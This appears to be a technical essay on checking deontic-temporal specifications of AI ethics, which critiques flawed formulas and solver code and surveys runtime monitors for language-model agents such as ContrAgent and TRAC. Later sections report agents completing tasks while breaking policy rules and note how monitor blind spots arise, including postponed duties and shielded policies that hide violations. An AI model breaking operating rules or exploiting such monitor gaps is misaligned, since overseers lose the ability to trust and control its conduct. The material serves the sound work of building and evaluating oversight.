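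The gloss of property (b) makes good credit or a good income necessary for approval, but the formula □(*credit* ∨ *income*) → *approve* makes it sufficient. A bank that approves everyone therefore satisfies the formula but breaks the rule in the gloss. The □ also covers only the condition, so the formula applies only to applicants who will have good credit or a good income at every moment from now on. This allows the bank to refuse a well-paid applicant with poor credit if she will lose her job in ten years.

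COMPAS's property (b) is also reversed, at least in the earlier version's code, which has ¬*sens* → *assess*. A program that assesses everyone by race satisfies this formula. The formula is false only when the program neither assesses a person nor considers their sensitive features, so a failure would not be evidence of discrimination. Yet Priya and Rao treat the property as equivalent to fairness when they argue that a system that fails it is unethical.

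Some of the general proofs confuse necessary and sufficient conditions, and the consequences are more serious. The earlier version's proof about explainability assumes that a system with an added explanation tool is ethical (*retrofit* → *ethical*). Under the other premises, an ethical system is not biased and a system that is not biased is fair, so attaching an explanation tool to COMPAS would make it fair. The same proof assumes that a system without built-in explainability is not transparent and therefore not ethical. Together with *retrofit* → *ethical*, this implies that every system with an added tool also has built-in explainability, although Priya and Rao define the two as distinct.

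Some of the formulas are correct. The formula ◇¬*fair* → ◇¬*ethical* matches its gloss, "If a system ever loses fairness, it will violate ethics", and follows from the premises. COMPAS's property (d) is essentially ¬*prior* → O¬*label*, which puts the person's record outside the obligation operator O and the program's act inside it. The loan system's property (c) correctly requires that two similar applicants be either both approved or both not approved.

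### Predicates and columns of data

A formula applies to a real system only after someone has decided which recorded data make each predicate true. In the March 2026 version, "the system assesses this person's risk" corresponds to the column *is_recid* in the COMPAS data, which records whether the person went on to reoffend. The statement inside property (a), *prior* → *assess*, then means that if a defendant has prior offences, she reoffended. This describes the defendant's behaviour, so changing the software would not affect whether it is true. COMPAS had scored everyone in the data, so under a more faithful interpretation, *assess* would be true of all of them.

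"Appeals" corresponds to a score of "High" in the COMPAS data and to a refusal in the loan data, neither of which records an actual appeal. In the loan case, the right of refused applicants to appeal becomes P(*refuse* → *refuse*). This formula is true of every system, including a bank that destroys all appeals, because *refuse* → *refuse* is a tautology and at least one ideal alternative exists.

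Property (c) for COMPAS needs two predicates, but the earlier version has only one. That version uses the symbol for "is a recidivist" to mean both what a person did and the label the program gives her. Mislabelling is a mismatch between the two, so a formula with a single symbol cannot describe it. If the symbol means the label, the ban protects only people without the label. If it means what the person did, the ban forbids her to reoffend and does not restrict the program.

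All the predicates in the case studies also keep the same value at every moment. On such a run, □p, ◇p and Xp have the same truth value as p, and p U q has the same truth value as q. Stable fairness is therefore equivalent to intermittent fairness, and a duty to decide at once is equivalent to a duty to decide some day. This means the case studies cannot test how the axioms handle changes over time.

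### What the printed code can return

The earlier version's code contains no deontic operators. It gives Z3 plain conditionals, and three of the five for the loan system are tautologies:

- Property (a) becomes: if someone applies, the system approves or does not approve.
- Property (c) becomes: if two applicants are similar, the system either approves both or does not approve both. The printed formula uses "not both" where it needs "neither", so it also allows the system to approve only one.
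- Property (d) becomes: if the system does not consider sensitive attributes, it approves or does not approve.

Priya and Rao report the last two formulas as unsatisfiable. Both are printed as tautologies, which no data could make unsatisfiable, so the reported results cannot come from the printed formulas.

The March 2026 code restores the operators as two functions, Perm and Obl, which each map a truth value to a truth value, and it places no conditions on them. Z3 can therefore interpret them in any way, so it can satisfy any single permission by making Perm always return "true", and any single prohibition of the form ¬Perm(...) by making Perm always return "false". If one of these properties were checked on its own, Z3 would report "satisfiable" whatever the system had done.

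The code also could not have produced the reported pattern of verdicts. It adds all the properties to one solver and never resets it, so each check covers the new property and all the earlier ones. For COMPAS, the solver first receives a permission, (a), and then an obligation, (b). Nothing connects Perm with Obl, so Z3 can make both return "true", and (b) cannot fail. If any check did fail, every later one would fail too, because adding a formula cannot remove a contradiction. Yet Priya and Rao report that COMPAS fails (b), (c) and (d) and then meets (e). The loan results also include a success after two failures.

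Adding the missing axioms would not repair the code. In standard deontic logic every tautology is obligatory, so Obl must return "true" for "true". Axiom D rules out obligatory contradictions, so Obl must return "false" for "false". Obl(p) then always has the same value as p, and since permission is the dual of obligation, so does Perm(p). Whatever happens is obligatory, so nobody can violate a duty. The problem is that a function of a truth value must return the same result for every false statement. If the bank neither answers an appeal nor shreds it today, both acts are false, and this code cannot make one obligatory and the other forbidden.

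A faithful encoding would give each predicate a moment and a run as arguments, and define Obl(p) as true exactly when p is true at that moment on every ideal run. The data would describe the actual run, and the norms would determine which runs are ideal.

With Perm and Obl as the identity function and a fresh solver for each property, a failure of (d) would still show, if the columns are right, that the records include someone labelled a recidivist who has no prior offences. A database query would find the same thing, and the failure would not show that race caused the label. Errors in the code do not show that either system is fair, so the printed evidence leaves that question open for both.

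Priya and Rao acknowledge that their checks are bounded, covering only finitely many steps, and that they concern only recorded decisions. These limits are sensible for an audit, because even a short log can reveal a breach. However, they do not account for the defects in the code, which would affect the verdicts even if the record were complete.

### Corrected formulas

In the table, O and P apply to what someone must or may do, while facts about a person appear outside them. The published formulas omit the symbols for individuals.

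| Requirement | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| At most one lapse, then permanent fairness | □(¬*fair* U *fair*) | O(*fair* U (¬*fair* U □*fair*)) |
| Fairness in training may not carry over | ¬□(*train* → *deploy*) | E◇(*train* ∧ ¬*deploy*) |
| No use of sensitive features | ¬P(*sens* → *label*) | □O¬*sens* |
| COMPAS may assess people with prior offences | P(*prior* → *assess*) | □(*prior* → P*assess*) |
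| A decision on every application | O(*approve* ∨ ¬*approve*) | □(*apply* → O(¬*closed* U (*approve* ∨ *refuse*))) |
| No approval without good credit or income | □(*credit* ∨ *income*) → *approve* | □((¬*credit* ∧ ¬*income*) → O¬*approve*) |
| Refused applicants may appeal | P(*refuse* → *appeal*) | □(*refuse* → ((P*appeal*) W *deadline*)) |

The second formula has no O because its gloss states a fact. Under the first, one lapse is acceptable, as it is in Priya and Rao's gloss. A drafter who regards every lapse as a violation should write O□*fair* and add a duty to repair the harm after a breach.

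### A procedure for reading a specification

The same kinds of mismatch occur elsewhere. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) specifies rules for software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's bank data. It also combines deontic and temporal operators and uses Z3. Five checks, in this order, are enough to find the main problems in such a specification, and this one provides an example for each.

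1. **Scope.** Find every O and P and mark what each one covers. Then describe a run that breaks the rule and ask whether the rule can still be true of it. If not, the formula is a constraint on behaviour, whatever its gloss. Adedeji and colleagues write their rules with O, but give them to Z3 as plain constraints. When they add a scenario that breaks a rule, Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" because the scenario contradicts the constraint. The result does not show that any software would obey the rule.

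2. **Time.** Write down one run that satisfies the formula and one that does not, and compare both with the English. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking for such a pair might have prevented some of their participants' errors. In Adedeji and colleagues' rule on consent, a recorded withdrawal makes consent invalid at all later times. A participant who withdraws in March and freely signs up again in May therefore makes the formula false, if her new consent counts as valid. The drafters may not have intended this.

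3. **Conditional.** Rewrite p → q as ¬p ∨ q, especially under O, P or a negation, and check which side is the condition. Adedeji and colleagues require that *if* a system is responsible, it is fair and does not discriminate. The rule has the form O(*responsible* → *fair*), which implies a duty to be fair only if there is also a duty to be responsible, and they state no such duty.

4. **Trigger.** Ask whether the condition ever became true. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example in which a program must cross a frozen lake, and if it visits a certain square, it must later visit a second one. Two routes of eight moves both satisfy the specification, but one avoids the first square, so the rule has no effect on it. The test is to replace the required outcome with something impossible and check the run again. For the appeal rule, this turns □(*appeal* → (¬*closed*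 U *answer*)) into □¬*appeal*. If the bank's log satisfies that as well, no appeal arrived, and the log is no evidence of how the bank treats appeals. Bacchiani also asks whether the program had an alternative, which matters if the bank has made appeals difficult to submit. When Adedeji and colleagues checked all their rules together, Z3 found a model in which nobody collects or uses data and nobody withdraws. They acknowledge that this model is vacuous, and they test separately that the rules allow lawful data collection.

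5. **Data mapping.** For each predicate, find the column, sensor or human judgement that makes it true, and read the formula again with that description in place of the name. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, who cite Priya and Rao's work as particularly relevant to their own, point out that a formally correct decision can still be inappropriate if the model classifies manipulative behaviour as harmless. In Adedeji and colleagues' specification, the predicate for withdrawal means that *the system records* a participant's withdrawal. Software that loses every withdrawal request would therefore satisfy the rule on withdrawal and could go on using the data.

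## Checking a specification: what each kind of verdict shows

When Z3 returned "satisfiable" for a property of COMPAS, Priya and Rao concluded that the software itself had the property, although the verdict was only about formulas. People can use tools to answer at least five questions about a specification, and it is easy to mistake one answer for another. In the table, a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

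| Question | Input | Procedure | Output | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone obey all the rules at once? | formulas | a solver looks for one run that satisfies them all | such a run, or "unsatisfiable" | the system obeys the rules |
| Did the recorded run comply? | formulas and a log | a program evaluates the formulas on the log | yes, no, or too little information | the system will comply in future |
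| Does every run of a model comply? | a formula and a finite model | a model checker explores the model | yes, or a run that breaks the rule | the real system complies |
| Has the current run broken a rule? | a formula and the states so far | a monitor updates its verdict after each state | satisfied, violated or still open | "still open" means compliance is still possible |
| How must the policy change? | a model, rewards and a rule | a program adjusts the policy | a new policy | this is the best policy that obeys the rule |

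### Can anyone obey all the rules?

A solver that returns "satisfiable" has found one run on which all the formulas are true, but that run may never trigger the conditional rules. The rules □(*appeal* → X*answer*) and □(*appeal* → X¬*answer*) contradict each other as soon as an appeal arrives, yet any run without appeals satisfies both. A drafter can reveal the conflict by adding ◇*appeal* and repeating the check. With many conditional rules, she has to test each trigger and each combination of triggers that can occur together.

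Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, build part of this test into ContrAgent, a tool that supervises language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about its conduct. The check looks for a run on which every assumption and guarantee is true, so no contract can pass just because its assumption is false. A guarantee that applies only after a trigger, such as a refund request, can still be true just because the trigger never occurs. If the check fails, ContrAgent lists the smallest sets of contracts that clash.

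Finding a clash between rules early matters because a program may later enforce them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that no run complies with an unsatisfiable specification, so a program enforcing one would have no compliant run to allow.

Permissions need a separate check in some logics. In *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021) distinguish contradictions from conflicts. Two norms contradict each other if a customer must do something between days 3 and 5 but must not do it between days 2 and 6. They conflict if she may do it between days 3 and 5 but must not do it on days 4 and 5, because she can obey by doing nothing but cannot make full use of the permission. A permission imposes no duty in their logic, so checking only duties would miss the conflict. They leave the algorithm for detecting both problems to later work.

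Z3 rejected all six violation scenarios that Adedeji and colleagues wrote for their rules on financial data. This is a reasonable test of the drafting, since a satisfiable scenario would have revealed a gap in the rules. However, the scenario in which an ethical oversight agent supervises a system that breaks the rules tests less than it appears to. The other rules already apply to every system in the model, so no such system can exist, and the formula about the agent has no effect on the verdict.

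### The cost of a consistency check

Satisfiability in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, so a program can decide it with memory at most polynomial in the length of the formulas. For DeoTEL in general, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed can grow exponentially. For a specification of length n = 50, a program that needs n² units of memory would use 2,500, while one that needs 2ⁿ would use about 10¹⁵. These are worst cases, and many small sets of rules are much easier to check.

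Three limits define the cheaper class of DeoTEL rules that Soldà and colleagues translate into linear temporal logic. A rule may not infer something about one moment from facts about a later moment, its conclusion may not contain "or", and statements may not support each other in a circle. For the attribute *use*, the translation works roughly as follows:

1. Replace O*use* with a new atom *must*, and O¬*use* with a new atom *ban*.
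2. Replace explicit evidence that *use* is false with an atom *unused*, and explicit permission with an atom *may*.
3. Add □¬(*use* ∧ *unused*) and □¬(*ban* ∧ *may*), so that no state contains a statement and its explicit negation. Treat *must* in the same way.
4. Add □¬(*must* ∧ *ban* ∧ ¬*use* ∧ ¬*unused*), which is DeoTEL's weakened version of axiom D.
5. For each atom, add a formula that makes it true exactly when some rule supports it.

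The attribute rule □O¬*use* becomes □*ban*, which is true even of a run on which the system uses the attribute every day. "Satisfiable" therefore means that the norms can all be in force together, even if the system violates them. To check whether a system can obey them, the drafter has to add □¬(*ban* ∧ *use*) and the corresponding formula for each of the other duties.

The same procedure can test whether a statement φ follows from the rules. The drafter adds ¬φ, and if the result is unsatisfiable, φ follows. Soldà and colleagues have not yet implemented DeoTEL, but they plan to use existing solvers.

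### Reading a verdict on a log

Logs are often incomplete, so an auditor who uses a solver needs two checks, one of the log together with the rule and one of the log together with the rule's negation. If only the first is satisfiable, the log shows compliance. If only the second is, the log shows a breach. If both are, the log does not contain enough information to decide. An auditor who runs only the first check resolves every gap in the bank's favour. For example, a log that does not record whether the bank answered an appeal is consistent with the appeal rule, so it would pass.

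Even a check of a complete log shows only whether the agent followed the rules that were tested. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores agents only on the final state of a database. They tested 37 policy rules that a program can decide from the names, inputs and order of the agent's tool calls, leaving out rules that need facts from the database. Claude 3.7, an older model, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. For each of those tasks, it broke a rule on at least one attempt. This shows that an agent can complete a task while breaking the rules, but not how much harm the breaches would have done, because the measure counts a minor slip the same as a wrongful refund.

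### Checking every run of a model

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), model an uncrewed aircraft that must avoid obstacles at an airport and take off. They label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and a program deletes the transitions that involve forbidden actions. The model checker NuSMV then evaluates six queries written in the branching-time logic CTL. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each query took between 41 and 116 milliseconds.

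These times show that the method is fast on small models, but the six questions test little about ethics. After the deletions, no remaining run contains a forbidden action, so the check could not have found one. Five of the questions test whether *some* path exists, such as E◇*takeoff*, and the sixth tests whether the aircraft never travels 250 metres. None tests whether the aircraft does what it ought to do. Ghosh and Smith's example of a duty is to move forward into take-off mode when there is no obstacle, which could be tested with A□(*clear* → AX*forward*). Testing prohibitions as well would require keeping the forbidden transitions in the model. Deleting them is a way to plan lawful behaviour, but it verifies a real aircraft only if something prevents the aircraft from taking them.

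Another check determines which duties an agent has. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) replace dominance act utilitarianism with expected act utilitarianism, which ranks actions by their probability-weighted average value. They describe outcomes in a probabilistic version of CTL, which can express "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground". An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure an outcome if following its optimal policy forever guarantees that outcome. This prevents future choices from weakening present duties, which they did in the earlier logic.

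Their first algorithm calculates a policy with the highest expected reward, removes all other actions from the model, and uses the probabilistic model checker Storm to check whether the remaining model satisfies the formula. By definition, an obligation requires every optimal policy to satisfy the formula, but the program keeps only one, so if several policies tie, it can report an obligation that the agent does not have. They tried it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. The checks they list times for each took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop.

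As with the highway controller, a positive result shows only what the rewards require. If the rewards made flying over the playground optimal, the drone would have an obligation to fly over it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also test a contrary-to-duty obligation. A drone ought to reach a checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. The first duty only requires the drone to make reaching the checkpoint likely, so a drone that chose the right action and was unlucky has fulfilled it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat being blown north as a violation, but the second duty is better described as one that applies after bad luck.

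### What a finite run can decide

A monitor has to give a verdict before the run is over. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses three verdicts. A formula is satisfied if it is true on every continuation of the run so far, violated if it is false on every continuation, and open otherwise. The table assumes that p and q can each be true or false at any moment, whatever happened before.

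| Formula | Can a finite run satisfy it for good? | Can a finite run violate it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| □p | no | yes, when p is first false |
| ◇p | yes, when p is first true | no |
| □◇p | no | no |
| p within 30 moments | yes, when p is first true | yes, if p is still false at the last of them |
| □(q → p within 30 moments) | no | yes, when one deadline passes without p |

No finite run can confirm or refute the formula □◇p, because any such run can continue with p always true or always false. Even a log of a million decisions, whether all fair or all unfair, therefore doesn't settle whether a system will be fair again and again.

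A deadline makes a duty checkable because it limits how many states matter. "p within 30 moments" is short for p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp and so on, up to 30 X's, so checking it takes at most 31 states. The deadline must also be certain to arrive. The closing of a file may not qualify, because the file might never be closed.

Kharraz and colleagues attach dates to events and use them to work out when a breach occurs. In their example, a customer should collect a parcel at home between days 3 and 5. If she misses the delivery and receives a notice, she has seven days to collect the parcel from the post office. If the notice comes on day 5 and she collects the parcel on day 18, the violation occurs on day 12. The log contains no event on day 12, so the monitor needs a clock as well. If it ran only when an event arrived, it would report the breach six days late. A prohibition, by contrast, is violated at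 the first forbidden act.

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC, unfolds □ and U one step at a time. After every state, it rewrites each formula to leave only what the rest of the run must satisfy, and it reports a violation when a formula simplifies to "false".

Xiao and colleagues, who use the same technique, note that such a report is always correct but may come late. Suppose the bank must keep an applicant's data forever and must also eventually delete them, written as □*kept* ∧ ◇¬*kept*. No run can satisfy this formula, but as long as the bank keeps the data, rewriting leaves the formula unchanged and the verdict stays open. To detect the conflict, the monitor would need to check whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, which takes much more computation than rewriting.

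ContrAgent settles open duties by treating the end of a session as the end of the run. If a customer should receive a confirmation after a refund, the duty stays pending until the session ends. ContrAgent then prompts the agent to send the confirmation and records a failure if the agent does not. This is sensible for a short conversation, but it adds a deadline that the original rule may not contain. On a finite run, □◇*fair* is true exactly when *fair* is true at the last moment, so a lender could pass by making only its final decision fair.

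### Monitors for language-model agents

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. Each domain has a written procedure, and some tasks include requests that the procedure forbids. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 91% | 32% | none |
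| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent, which helps explain why it interferes so little with permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that prompting blocked fell to 45%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The benchmark's procedures come in a structured form that is easy to translate into contracts, so the results are good evidence that ContrAgent can enforce clear rules, but weaker evidence that it can enforce an ordinary policy document.

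Language models can also judge complete logs themselves, but Alamdari and colleagues found that long gaps between events cause errors. In one experiment, models had to decide whether event B ever followed event A, with 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models' accuracy began to fall at a gap of about 10 steps and dropped almost to chance. The strongest models handled this rule but became less accurate on a more complex one. Newer models may do better.

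In TRAC, the language model only labels each step, and the rewriting procedure does the temporal reasoning. Small models used this way did better than the largest models judging alone. The correct answers came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, so only labelling errors could make TRAC's answers wrong. The test shows the benefit of separating labelling from temporal reasoning, but not whether the formulas express the right rules.

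Some monitors check only what has happened so far, such as TemporalGuard, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes as checking conversations against safety rules about the past. For limits on rates, such as the rate of false alarms, *SoK* recommends a language with counting. A bank that defines unfairness as a difference in approval rates needs either such a language or a separate program that calculates the rates and passes the monitor a single atom, *unfair*.

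Permitting an action can create a duty that a monitor must then check. In an example from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an agent may install software if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. The supervising program allows the installation and returns the duty to the agent with the result. An approved installation therefore doesn't show that anyone sent the notification. The rule sets no deadline, so a monitor would need one before it could report a breach.

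### Changing a policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas' second algorithm changes a policy that breaks a rule. In their example, a drone gets the highest reward by flying straight to a hospital, but the designers want it to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The algorithm adjusts the probability of each action in small steps. While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, each step increases it, and otherwise each step raises the expected reward. The reward fell from 142 to nearly 120, while the probability settled around the threshold. Averaging the two kinds of adjustment at every step brought the probability close to 1 but reduced the reward to just under 110.

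In a harder test, the agent had to discover the rewards in 24 random grids while a shield blocked forbidden moves. The average probability of obeying the rule rose but levelled off below the threshold. When the shielded agent pursued only reward, its average probability of obeying the rule without the shield fell below 0.2. A shielded agent's log can therefore contain no violations even if its policy would usually break the rule without the shield.

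In this algorithm, unlike in the logic, an "obligation" is a requirement that comes from the designers. Under the logic, if the drone's optimal policy crosses the playground, the drone has no obligation to avoid it, so there is no breach to correct. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the difference explicit by separating the mission reward from a second, unstated reward behind the duty. They concede that defining the second reward may itself require a logical formula, which would make deriving duties from rewards circular.

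Their algorithm improves a policy one action at a time, using only actions that keep the probability of obeying the rule high enough. They claim it always ends with a lawful policy that no single change can improve, though a better one may exist. On a six-state model, random exploration found the best lawful policy in at most 42 of 100 trials for the harder of two rules.

The proof that each new policy remains lawful has a gap. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.5. Its first move succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck. From the next state, one action always reaches the goal, and another with a higher reward reaches it half the time. The algorithm accepts the higher-reward action because it meets the 0.5 threshold in that state, but the robot's chance of success from the start falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in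 their experiments, and other users of the algorithm should too.

Drechsler and Plump rank the available actions instead of setting a threshold. Each ethical property in "Formal Raising" has a priority, and some are hard rules that take precedence over all others. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which they violate different numbers of properties, and ranks the action with fewer violations there higher. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), but telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), so the program ranks the lie higher. It still records the lie as a violation, so the highest-ranked action does not necessarily comply with every property. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the rules do not determine which is better.

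The demonstration program handles only single actions. Drechsler and Plump outline how to extend the ranking to whole runs by using a monitor's verdict for each temporal property. They do not explain how to rank a run in which a duty is still open. If an open duty does not count as a violation, an agent can improve its ranking by postponing the duty, unless there is a deadline. Each property also counts at most once, so a run in which the agent lies once ranks the same as a run in which it lies a hundred times.

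### From events to propositions

Every verdict depends on the labels that turn events into propositions. Alamdari and colleagues assume perfect labels when they prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct. Small error rates matter because some verdicts are permanent. Suppose a program wrongly reports *use* in one state out of 1,000, and its errors are independent. Over 1,000 states, the chance of at least one false violation of □¬*use* is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ◇*answer*, one false report of an answer permanently marks the duty as satisfied. One version of TRAC resets after a violation, so an auditor can count violations instead of relying on the first.

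ContrAgent uses fixed tests, such as whether a tool call contains a certain value, so it avoids random labelling errors and always gives the same log the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong. R-Judge is a collection of 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent missed about 39 of the unsafe records (13%), and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues report that the missed cases depended on meaning rather than procedure.

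"Manipulative" is a label of this kind. Drechsler and Plump warn about it with an example where an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let her decide. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) separate each policy clause into parts about place, time and the meaning of text. They check each part separately and keep track of where the combined verdict came from. An auditor can then see when a verdict depends on an interpretation of text, though the interpretation may still be wrong.

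Some labels depend on human judgements that are not in any log. Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether someone has the capacity to consent may require a clinician, and that whether consent is voluntary depends on the person's circumstances. Their rules also take the purpose of the research as given, so software could satisfy every formula by collecting only the data it needs, even if the study should not be conducted.
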